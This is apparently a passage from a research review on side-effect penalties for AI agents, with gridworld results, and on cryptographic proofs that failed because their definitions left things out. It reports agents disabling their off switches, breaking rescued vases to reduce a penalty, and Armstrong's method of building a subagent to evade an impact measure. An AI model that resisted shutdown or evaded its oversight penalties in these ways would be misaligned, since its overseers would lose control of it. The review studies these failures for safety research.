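An example with two vases shows how unreachability and relative reachability differ. Each vase is intact or broken, so there are four states, and the agent can reach all of them from the baseline, where both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases because the agent can't restore the baseline, so an agent that has to break one vase has no reason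 to spare the other. Relative reachability has a milder version of the same problem. The penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.999 for ten vases and barely higher for a hundred.

Relative reachability uses max(d, 0), where d is the baseline value minus the current value, so it penalises only decreases in what the agent can do. Attainable utility uses |d|, which penalises increases as well. This is also a choice, since either function can be used with either measure.

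### Four small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in gridworlds, which are small environments made of square cells. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the value of every action in every situation. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, with random exploration fading out over the first 9,000. The researchers combined the three baselines with eight versions of the deviation measures, which differed in discounting and in whether increases counted, for a total of 24 penalties. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because it had trouble converging. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

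For each penalty, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best. They measured performance with a score that the agent never saw, which reflected what the designer really wanted. They rescaled this score so that 1 was the best possible result and 0 was the result of the unwanted behaviour.

This tuning makes the failures more informative than the successes, because a penalty that failed did so even at the best of eight weights, and a real-world designer has no hidden score for choosing the weight. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) objects that the range of good weights can be very narrow, so lowering the weight by a single step could take the agent from doing nothing to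 doing harm.

**Sushi.** A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and can get there just as fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the dish, because letting the customer eat it would count as a departure from the starting state. The other two baselines prevented this, since the customer would also have eaten the dish if the agent had done nothing. With unreachability, the agent left the dish alone even under the starting-state baseline, but only because it can never return to the starting state in this world, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect its choice.

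In one experiment, the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. With the inaction baseline, many of the agents rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty until it destroys the vase.

Whether this happens can depend on the discount factor alone. Suppose that the agent has rescued the vase and is three steps from the baseline state, in which the vase is broken. With γ = 0.99, the unreachability is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03, at every remaining step. The agent already has its reward of 50, and moving doesn't reduce it, so even a very small β makes breaking the vase worthwhile. With γ = 1, the unreachability is 0 because the agent could still break the vase. With no penalty to avoid, the agent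 leaves it alone. The discount factor has the same effect under relative reachability if that measure penalises only decreases in reachability.

**Box.** A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a short route and push the box into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. The sideways push isn't fully reversible either, because it leaves the agent on the other side of the box. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, so under this measure the agent pushed the box into the corner with every baseline. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the longer route, because a box in a corner rules out many more states.

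In the off-switch test, the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless the agent disables the switch. With the inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the measure used max(d, 0), but not when it used |d|.

For any state that the agent could reach if it kept running, reachability would be 0 if the agent had done nothing, because it would now be off. If the agent has disabled the switch, reachability is close to 1. With that value rounded to 1, the truncated difference max(0 − 1, 0) is 0, so evading shutdown incurs no penalty, while the absolute difference |0 − 1| is 1, the largest possible penalty.

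The same arithmetic causes trouble in the vase world. Once the vase has broken in the baseline, states with an intact vase have a reachability of 0 there and close to 1 for an agent that has rescued it. Under |d|, the rescue therefore counts as a large impact, even without discounting, and the agent breaks the vase. Saving a vase and evading shutdown both increase what the agent can reach compared with inaction, so a designer who uses this baseline with relative reachability has to get one of them wrong:

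| Baseline and measure | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state, relative reachability | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Inaction, undiscounted unreachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Inaction, discounted relative reachability, max(d, 0) | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Inaction, undiscounted relative reachability, max(d, 0) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
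| Inaction, undiscounted relative reachability, \|d\| | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction, relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Passes | Not tested |

None of the penalties with the starting-state or inaction baseline passed in all four worlds. Stepwise inaction avoids the conflict because the agent receives a penalty for the rescue only once, when it happens. On the next step, the intact vase is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues had no off-switch results for this baseline because their method of calculating it required a deterministic world.

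The off-switch result also depends on how the environment represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues report that the pattern disappears in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

### A second study

Turner and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their own method, attainable utility preservation, which combines the attainable utility measure, including the absolute value, with the stepwise inaction baseline. They used five gridworlds and, by default, 30 randomly generated reward functions. These functions had nothing to do with vases or switches, but an agent that can achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. As few as five reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

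The full method passed in all five worlds. The researchers then changed one clause at a time:

- With the starting-state baseline, the agent disabled its off switch and also blocked a pallet that it should have left alone.
- With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt.
- With a penalty only for decreases, it disabled its off switch.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post that summarises both studies, reports that separate implementations gave similar results except for the starting-state baseline with the off switch. With that baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The weight of the penalty may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues picked the best weight for each penalty, whereas Turner and colleagues compared the variants at a fixed weight of 0.67. Turner and colleagues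 found that their starting-state agent left the switch alone only at weights above 1.

A gridworld can prove that a flip exists. But the researchers designed each world to provoke a particular failure, so the proportion of worlds in which a penalty fails doesn't measure how often it would fail elsewhere. Passing every test is also weak evidence of safety, because the tests cover only failures that somebody had already thought of. Krakovna and colleagues called avoiding these failures "a bare minimum". Researchers soon found problems with stepwise inaction that these worlds had not revealed.

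### Effects that arrive late

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is in mid-air and will break whether or not the agent does anything more. By the time it lands, the stepwise baseline includes the broken vase, so a simple comparison at each step never penalises the agent for breaking it.

Turner and colleagues give a numerical example with an off switch. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the real choice is between running indefinitely and shutting down. A version of their agent that made only this one-step comparison failed the off-switch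 test.

The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The penalty compares the rollout after the agent's action with the rollout after doing nothing. The vase is broken in the first rollout and intact in the second, so the agent receives the penalty when it drops the vase.

Rollouts create a different problem, which Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, illustrated with a car. The agent has to accelerate to reach its destination. If it then does nothing, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The rollout therefore penalises the agent for the collision as soon as it accelerates, and it doesn't get this penalty back by braking later. In an example with invented numbers, arriving is worth 20, the penalty for the collision is 5, and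 stopping at the light costs 1:

| Baseline | Run the red light | Stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 5 − 1 = 14 |
| Inaction | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

Stepwise inaction solved the vase problem by removing any reason for the agent to undo the effects of its actions. But undoing them is sometimes useful, as when the agent brakes or closes the front door on its way to the shops. A good penalty would encourage the agent to reverse effects that are only a means to completing its task, and discourage it from reversing the task's intended result.

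Krakovna proposes returning to the inaction baseline and designing the task reward to give the agent a reason to preserve the result. If the agent earns a reward for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it, the agent no longer benefits from breaking it. Where this isn't feasible, the designer could restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward.

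Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks in rewarding every state in which the task is complete. The reward might be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects of those states. Some tasks have no end point. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid being shut down. So a change that fixes the vase world could bring back the off-switch failure.

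### When doing nothing is dangerous

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. This is reasonable for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving such a car would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it, because the crash in the baseline would spill the coffee too. Starting the baseline from the initial state doesn't necessarily help because, as Lindner and colleagues note, the car is already moving if the agent takes over from a human driver.

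A better baseline for driving would be to follow the road, but somebody who understands the task has to supply it, and impact measures were appealing because they would work without such knowledge. Lindner and colleagues consider designing safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control an open problem. Rollouts in which the agent does nothing have a related flaw. If a robot is considering a jump, its rollout includes the jump but not the landing, because the robot isn't allowed to act again.

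An agent that predicts the world very accurately has the opposite problem. In a chaotic environment, even a small movement eventually changes the weather, so every action has a very different outcome from doing nothing. The agent never acts if β is high, but if β is low it may not avoid serious harm, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a different pattern of clouds from a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two specific futures, which would average out such differences, but they knew of no method that did this.

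A measure of change must also distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In another of their examples, a chemical plant's penalty depends only on the mass of waste it releases. The plant would then choose a process that emits 1 kilogram of poison over one that emits 10 kilograms of oxygen, and no value of β corrects this.

### Building another agent

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a loophole in relative reachability and attainable utility, two impact measures that depend on what the agent itself could do. If the agent builds a subagent, the subagent's abilities count only as far as they affect the agent's own.

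Armstrong's example has a blue button, which the agent earns a reward for pressing, and a red button, which defines the penalty. The penalty grows when the agent's ability to get the red button pressed changes. With stepwise inaction, the agent can evade it as follows:

1. It assembles a subagent beside itself and programs it to stand still for two turns, then do whatever the agent would like done.
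2. At every stage of construction, the agent's best way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there itself. The subagent's two idle turns ensure that it can't help or get in the way. The agent's ability stays the same, so there is no penalty.
3. From then on, the agent does nothing. Its behaviour is identical to the baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

Rollouts that use the same inaction policy block this version of the trick. The agent really is doing nothing, so the subagent cannot behave well in the predicted future and badly in the real one. The penalty then works like an inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists.

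The inaction baseline is harder to evade, but only in one direction. Suppose the agent starts eight turns from the red button and is penalized for getting any closer, because that would make it better able to press the button. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the agent has to take a 28-turn detour. A subagent can take the short route in 9 turns while the agent stays where it is. If building the subagent takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty, the agent does better by building it than by taking the detour. The subagent must not take orders from the agent, because being able to order it to press the red button would make the agent itself better able to get the button pressed.

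A penalty for losing abilities is more robust. In a variation of the example, the agent must give up its own legs to make the subagent mobile. The agent can then no longer reach the red button, and an independent subagent can't remove the resulting penalty. Armstrong concludes that, with the inaction baseline, subagents mostly neutralise attainable utility but not relative reachability in its usual form, which penalises only decreases. This further complicates the choice between max(d, 0) and |d|, because the off-switch experiment showed that a penalty for increases can be necessary, but a subagent can hide increases.

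Another option is to avoid measures that refer to the agent's abilities. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that, with the inaction baseline, a subagent makes no difference to a measure that doesn't mention the agent. It also argues that a subagent undermines every impact measure with the stepwise inaction baseline, which performed best in the gridworlds.

One reply is that a well-chosen auxiliary reward would make the penalty for building a subagent large. For example, this reward could be given in every state except the one just before the subagent exists. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong answers that the designer would first have to define what a subagent is, which may be impossible. The penalty would also have to exceed the total the agent would incur without a subagent, because the agent incurs no further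 penalty after building one.

Defining subagents might not be enough, because an agent could get the same benefit by restricting itself. For instance, it could disable its ability to turn while it walks, then go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it. The general weakness is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, which the agent can change.

Armstrong's argument is a worked example, not an experiment. The agent must understand its own penalty well enough to program around it, which a tabular Q-learner cannot do. With many auxiliary rewards, the subagent would have to keep many abilities constant at once. But the gridworld results are not evidence against the argument, because no gridworld has the parts for a second robot. Nayebi's low-impact score avoids the subagent problem only by assumption.

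### Richer environments

Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Attainable utility is easier to scale. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that measuring attainable utility with a single randomly generated reward function was enough for an agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects in environments far more complex than the original gridworlds.

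*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave, but penalises only negative changes. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its off switch when it used that combination. The newer agent may not do the same, but this is an obvious thing to test.

Some choices may matter less outside gridworlds. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied a penalty inspired by attainable utility to language-model agents and got nearly the same result with four different baseline actions.

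*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them, not when training them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines side effects by whether the user authorised the action, which requires no baseline. It gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent took an unauthorised action with side effects, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous, and it varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar shares of their tasks.

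*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) looks for "harmful success" by coding agents, which means finishing a harmless task while causing damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. An agent that causes the same damage but fails at its task would not count.

The same action can be scored differently under these definitions and under an impact measure. Sending a routine email to the wrong colleague hardly changes what an agent can do next, but it is unauthorised. Permanently deleting a large archive at the user's request is authorised, but relative reachability would penalise it heavily. Scoring the same runs under both kinds of definition would show how often the results differ in ordinary office work, which gridworld experiments cannot show.

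## Deployed systems that were proved secure under an incomplete definition

Alignment theorems have almost no track record in deployed systems, so this section draws on cryptography, where people have relied on proved encryption for decades while others tried to break it. In three well-documented cases, involving remote login, Wi-Fi and calculation on encrypted data, a system with a security proof turned out to be insecure because the definition or the model left something out.

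### SSH and messages that arrive in pieces

SSH (Secure Shell) is the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. It sends data in packets, each containing a length field, a message and padding, usually all encrypted. Each packet ends with a tag, a short code that only someone with the shared key can compute. Both sides count packets, and the tag depends on the count, so the receiver should notice if a packet is altered, missing or out of order.

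In 2002, Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre found a theoretical weakness in the standard version of SSH and proved that several slightly modified versions were secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. In their model, the decryption algorithm receives a complete ciphertext and returns either the message or a single error symbol, ⊥.

A real SSH server can't work like this. Data arrives over the network in pieces, and the server has to decrypt the length field to find out how much more to wait for before it can check the tag. Its visible behaviour therefore depends on decrypted data that it hasn't yet authenticated.

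In 2009, *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, by Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, showed that this behaviour leaked parts of messages. Against OpenSSH, the dominant implementation, an attacker could recover 32 bits of an encrypted block with a probability of 2⁻¹⁸, or about one in 262,000. A blind guess at 32 bits is right only once in 4.3 billion tries, and a guesser wouldn't know when it was right. Each attempt broke the connection, which limited the damage. One of the variants proved secure in 2002 would have been at least as vulnerable as the version in use if OpenSSH had implemented it in the obvious way.

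The 2002 model has no length field and returns the same error whatever went wrong, whereas OpenSSH reacted differently to different errors. The assumption of a single error matters even apart from the missing length field. In the standard setting, if a scheme has secrecy under chosen-plaintext attack and nobody can forge a valid ciphertext, it also has secrecy under chosen-ciphertext attack. Albrecht sketches the proof in the lecture on definitions. Since nobody can forge a valid ciphertext, the receiver rejects every altered one, and the attacker could have predicted the error "⊥" without asking.

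The proof fails if the receiver can return two different error messages. Suppose the receiver rejects an altered ciphertext with "error 0" if the message inside begins with 0, and with "error 1" if it begins with 1. Encryption hasn't changed, so the scheme still has secrecy under chosen-plaintext attack. The receiver still rejects every altered ciphertext, so forgery is still impossible. But each rejection reveals one bit of a message. Merging the two errors into one may not be enough in practice, because the checks behind them take different amounts of time.

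### Repairing the definition, then repairing the repair

*Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) gives a definition that covers this behaviour and proves that SSH meets it when encrypting in counter mode, an alternative to the mode that had leaked. *Security of Symmetric Encryption in the Presence of Ciphertext Fragmentation* (Boldyreva, Degabriele and colleagues, 2012) gives the first general treatment of ciphertexts that arrive in fragments.

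Their definition had the opposite fault. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, 2016) reported that it permitted trivial attacks on any scheme, so no scheme could meet it. The paper corrected the definition, added one for integrity, and proved that three newer ways of encrypting SSH traffic met both: AES-GCM, ChaCha20-Poly1305 and a version of Encrypt-then-MAC, which computes the tag from the ciphertext instead of the message. OpenSSH's own version of Encrypt-then-MAC compared the tag only after decrypting, so the proof covers a corrected version, which OpenSSH adopted in 2016.

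A better definition doesn't protect a server that nobody updates. In late 2015, the same researchers scanned the internet for SSH servers. About a million, or roughly 6% of those they found, were probably still vulnerable to the 2009 attack or a variant of it.

### Counters that did not start at zero

The 2016 proofs assumed that both packet counters are at zero when encryption begins. In SSH, the counters started when the connection opened, while messages were still unprotected, and did not reset when encryption began. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) showed that an attacker could shift the counters by interfering with the unprotected messages, and then remove packets from the start of the encrypted stream without either side noticing. The attacker could use this to turn off a new protection against eavesdroppers who infer what someone is typing from keystroke timing.

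SSH's designers had always accepted that an attacker can cut off the end of a conversation, since an interactive protocol has to process each packet without waiting for later ones. But cutting off the beginning clearly violated the property that the proofs were supposed to establish. The attack worked best against ChaCha20-Poly1305, and 71.6% of SSH servers supported at least one affected mode.

The published paper analysed the right property, but its false assumption about the counters was hard to spot because it left out the pseudocode that set them to zero. One of its authors, Torben Hansen, gave that pseudocode elsewhere. According to Bäumer and colleagues, David Cadé and Bruno Blanchet had analysed SSH in a model where the attacker did control the counters, because their proof software couldn't store changing values. This was a suitable way to model the counters, but Cadé and Blanchet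 were proving other properties and didn't consider missing packets.

OpenSSH's developers changed the protocol to match the proofs by resetting the counters to zero when encryption begins. By February 2024, 28 vendors had released the fix, and *SSH Strict KEX extension* (Miller, 2025) is a draft internet standard for it.

Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026), in *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, instead changed the definition to fit the original protocol. In their security game, the attacker may choose part of the channel's state, which for SSH means the counters. The game has three versions. In the first, the attacker sees only ciphertexts, in the second it also learns the messages, and in the third it chooses them. The results for integrity are:

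| Way of encrypting | Sees ciphertexts | Learns messages | Chooses messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES-GCM | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| Encrypt-and-MAC, CBC mode | Secure | Secure | Broken |
| Encrypt-and-MAC, counter mode | Secure | Broken | Broken |
| Encrypt-then-MAC | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Broken | Broken | Broken |

SSH's original design, Encrypt-and-MAC, computes the tag from the message. Combined with CBC, the mode that leaked in 2009, it does better in this game than two of the modes with proofs from 2016. These results are consistent because the 2009 attack was on secrecy and this game tests integrity. The game also ignores what the application does, so a mode can be "broken" even when an attack is impractical. Removing packets from an Encrypt-then-MAC channel usually garbles what follows and makes the application fail, which is why Bäumer and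 colleagues had rated some of these modes as hard to exploit.

### Wi-Fi and the moment a key comes into use

WPA2 is the security protocol most Wi-Fi networks have relied on. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, and the two derive a fresh key from a secret they already share, such as the Wi-Fi password. As *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) recounts, Changhua He and colleagues proved in 2005 that this handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with and replays its messages. The proof appears to be correct.

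Other theorems guarantee that the encryption using the key is secure, as long as a device never uses the same nonce twice with the same key. A nonce is a "number used once", and in WPA2 it is a counter that goes up with every packet.

Neither set of theorems covers the step in between. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) explains that under the Wi-Fi standard, a device first derives a key and must then install it before encrypting with it. Installing a key also resets the nonce. Because radio messages sometimes get lost, the standard lets the access point resend part of the handshake, and a device that received this part twice would install the same key again and restart its nonces from the beginning.

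Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed in 2017 that an attacker could make a WPA2 device encrypt two messages with the same key and nonce. The same mask then hides both messages, so anyone who knows one can work out the other. With one of WPA2's three encryption protocols, an attacker could also forge messages in both directions.

None of this requires the attacker to learn the key, so the 2005 theorem, which established that the key stays secret, was still true. It did not establish that traffic stays secret, which is what users want. The theorems about encryption were also true, but their condition no longer held. To combine them with the 2005 theorem, someone would have had to prove that the handshake never makes a device install the same key twice, and that was false.

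Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures with only an informal argument that they would work, and IEEE, the organisation behind the standard, adopted a slightly different countermeasure. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both their own countermeasures and IEEE's. They concluded that preventing key reinstallation was harder than expected and called for formal models of the standard.

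Cremers and colleagues say that theirs was the first analysis, by any method, detailed enough to capture these attacks. Their model includes key installation and several mechanisms that interact with it, including a power-saving mode that looks irrelevant to security but gave attackers another way to cause a reinstallation. Models of this kind usually assume that encryption is perfect, so nobody without the key can learn anything. Repeating a nonce is harmless under that assumption, so a model that included key installation would still have missed the problem. Cremers and colleagues therefore changed the assumption by giving the attacker the ability to exploit repeated nonces.

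Their model reproduces the known attacks when the countermeasures are left out. They proved that, with certain countermeasures, the keys stay secret and the two sides of the handshake authenticate each other. The first result makes the second more credible, because a model in which the unpatched protocol looked secure couldn't have shown that a patch was necessary or sufficient.

### Encrypted calculations with small errors

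Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted data that it can't read. In 2017, Jung Hee Cheon and three colleagues introduced CKKS, a scheme whose calculations are approximate, so the decrypted result is slightly off. Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues say approximate schemes are among the most efficient and are particularly suitable for machine learning.

CKKS satisfies secrecy under chosen-plaintext attack, the standard security definition for a passive attacker, who observes but doesn't interfere. Under this definition, the attacker never sees anything decrypted, but in practice people often share decrypted results. For example, a hospital might decrypt and publish an average that a cloud company calculated from encrypted patient records.

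There seemed to be no need for a separate clause about this. Suppose that the adversary chose the inputs 2 and 3 and knows that the server multiplied them. Learning that the decrypted result is 6 tells the adversary nothing new. As OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* explains, this reasoning is well established for schemes that decrypt correctly. (OpenFHE is a software library for homomorphic encryption.)

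An approximate encryption scheme might return 6.0003 when the exact answer is 6. The adversary can subtract 6 and learn the error, which it couldn't have calculated from the inputs. The error comes partly from the random noise that protects the secret key. In 2021, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that shared decrypted results could reveal enough for a passive observer to recover the key. The original guarantee still holds for anyone who keeps every decrypted result private.

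Li and Micciancio's replacement definition, IND-CPA-D, lets the adversary see decrypted results, but only of honestly encrypted data and honest calculations on it. This attack is much weaker than an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, which no homomorphic scheme can withstand because such schemes are meant to let others turn ciphertexts into related ones.

The old and new definitions are equivalent for schemes that always decrypt exactly. They are not equivalent for approximate schemes, since CKKS satisfies the old definition but not the new one. Even for a scheme that is meant to be exact, the definitions are equivalent only if decryption errors are rare enough, because a wrong answer is also something the adversary couldn't have predicted.

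*Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, 2022) showed how to convert any approximate scheme that meets the old definition into one that meets the new one. The conversion uses differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, to add enough random noise to each result to hide the revealing error.

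The repair makes results less accurate, and the loss depends on another choice in the definition, the number q of results that the adversary may see. Each result reveals a little more, so the noise must grow roughly with the square root of q. Allowing 10,000 results instead of one requires about 100 times as much noise, which removes two decimal places of accuracy.

Later work has tried to reduce this cost. Bossuat, Costache and colleagues, in *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, used the version of the definition that limits q. Ogilvie (2025), in *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*, aimed to meet the stronger definition with less noise.

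### The dispute over provable security

Cryptographers disagree on what to conclude about their method from failures like these. In *Another look at security definitions*, Koblitz and Menezes (2013) found a "surprising amount of uncertainty" about which definitions are right. They argue that even logically elegant definitions overlook many types of attack.

SSH is a good example. Researchers found serious faults in its models and definitions in 2009, 2016 and 2023, even though a security proof for SSH already existed each time.

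Such theorems can give false assurance. Miller, an OpenSSH developer, listed several of the earlier analyses in a talk and added, "So we all thought it was safe". A proof does harm if engineers stop looking for flaws because of it, or switch to a proved variant that is no better than what they have. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson value proofs, but after breaking a proved variant they asked how anyone can know that a recommended change fixes SSH.

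Defenders of the method, including Phillip Rogaway, Jonathan Katz and Oded Goldreich, answer that precise definitions made it possible to find and repair the gaps. Before Goldwasser and Micali defined secrecy in 1982, the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it. When someone did break it, designers had no stated assumption to correct, so they could easily repeat the mistake in the next scheme. In SSH, by contrast, researchers could trace the failure to a missing length field or to a line of pseudocode that set a counter to zero.

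Rogaway's favourite evidence is an encryption mode that the US National Security Agency (NSA) proposed in 2001. In a passage Albrecht quotes in the lecture, Rogaway describes breaking it in less than a day and says another team also broke it almost immediately. The agency had plenty of expertise, but Rogaway thinks it lacked the definition of authenticated encryption, and that anyone who understood that definition could see the scheme wouldn't work.

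Defenders can also reply that the false assurance comes from how people report theorems. Albrecht tells students not to say that a scheme "is secure", but to name the definition it meets and explain what that means. "Secure if ciphertexts arrive whole and every error looks the same" would have prompted readers in 2002 to ask whether those conditions held in practice. But an author can only state a condition they know about. The 2002 paper acknowledges that decryption can fail in different ways, but its model omits the length field.

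The three cases give mixed support to the claim that definitions made the gaps findable. Li and Micciancio's discovery fits it best, since the gap was in a standard argument that one definition implied another. But Vanhoef noticed the Wi-Fi flaw while rereading source code, and Albrecht, Paterson and Watson concluded that studying a specification isn't enough without also studying its implementations. The case for formal definitions is stronger for repairs. The first Wi-Fi fixes relied on informal arguments and failed within about a year, and it took a formal model to establish which later fixes were sufficient.

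These cases give anyone deciding whether to rely on a guarantee more reason to worry about Koblitz and Menezes's objection. The gaps in the SSH proofs each took about seven years to find, the one in Wi-Fi took twelve, and the one in CKKS took about four. A few years without a known gap are therefore weak evidence that a proof's definition is complete.

### How far the record carries over to alignment

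These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often proved systems fail. An estimate would also have to include the proved systems that have held up and the flaws that researchers removed before deployment. For example, Bäumer and colleagues mention that in 2015 Cédric Fournet warned of a similar weakness in the packet counters of a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most websites. The draft changed, and nobody knows of such an attack on the final version. A list of famous failures omits successes like this one, but it also omits flaws that nobody has found or that someone has found and kept secret, so it could overstate or understate how often proved systems fail.

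Once researchers had demonstrated the attacks, hardly anyone disputed that a stranger shouldn't be able to read Wi-Fi traffic or delete SSH packets. The difficulty was writing the requirement down completely. When a definition concerns human goals, people can also disagree about whether a given case is a failure at all. For example, they disagree about whether an assistant should ever act without permission for its user's benefit, and whether manipulation is acceptable if it leaves people better off. A counterexample to a definition of corrigibility may therefore not settle whether the definition is wrong, because some people will regard the behaviour as correct.

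Cryptographers could also test a suspected gap on their own machines, and vendors could then patch the affected devices. An AI system deployed under a faulty definition of corrigibility, by contrast, might resist being patched.

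## Finding load-bearing choices by analysing the proof

The gaps in the SSH, Wi-Fi and CKKS guarantees went unnoticed for years. Theorists can look for such gaps much earlier, using only the theorem and its proof. They have about half a dozen methods for doing this by hand, and with any one of them they can miss choices that they would find with another.

### Tracing each clause to a step of the proof

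The most direct method is to go through the proof and note which clauses each step relies on. If no step uses a clause, the theorem holds without it. If a step uses something the theorem doesn't mention, that is a hidden assumption.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote the classic account of how hidden assumptions come to light and reshape definitions. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, follows an imaginary class discussing a theorem about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The proof has three steps:

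1. Remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface flat. It is now enough to show that V − E + F = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex, so the total still stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

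A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has a total of 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Step 1 fails because the inner surface isn't attached to the outer one and can't be stretched flat along with it. A large cube with a small cube glued to the middle of its top face has a total of 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Here step 2 fails because the top face is now a ring around the small cube, and a line from the ring's inner boundary to its outer boundary adds an edge without cutting the face in two.

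One response, which Lakatos called "monster-barring", is to insist that these solids aren't real polyhedra. This saves the theorem without explaining what went wrong, so the next odd solid will need another ban. The alternative is to find the failed step and make it a condition. The theorem then covers polyhedra that can be flattened once a face is removed, and whose faces each split into separate pieces when cut from edge to edge. Gregory Currie explains that when a counterexample refutes the theorem but none of the stated steps, some hidden step must be false and has to become a condition too. Campbell makes a similar point in *Grappling with Monsters* about the second solid, which forces mathematicians to decide exactly what a face is.

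*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes a passage in which Lakatos also recommends checking whether the new condition appears in the proofs of other theorems. If it does, it is probably important. Control over subagents is such a condition in alignment. Nayebi and Hudson both have to assume something about it, and Armstrong's loophole in impact measures works because nothing guarantees it.

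The weakness of this method is that it reveals what one proof uses, which may be more than the theorem needs.

### Changing assumptions singly, then in pairs

In *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* (1987), Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer analysed a proof by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson and then tested what they found. The proof concerns computers that each start with a 0 or a 1 and exchange messages until they agree on one value. It shows that no deterministic method can guarantee agreement if the timing is completely unpredictable and even one computer may crash.

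The proof uses three kinds of unpredictability: computers may pause for any length of time, messages may take any length of time, and messages may arrive in the wrong order. Dolev and colleagues found that the first is unnecessary. Agreement is still impossible if the computers run in lockstep. They then varied five choices:

| Choice | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
| --- | --- | --- |
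| Computer speed | Within a fixed ratio of each other | Pauses of any length |
| Delivery time | Below a fixed limit | Any finite delay |
| Message order | Order of sending | Any order |
| Sending | To everyone in one step | To one computer per step |
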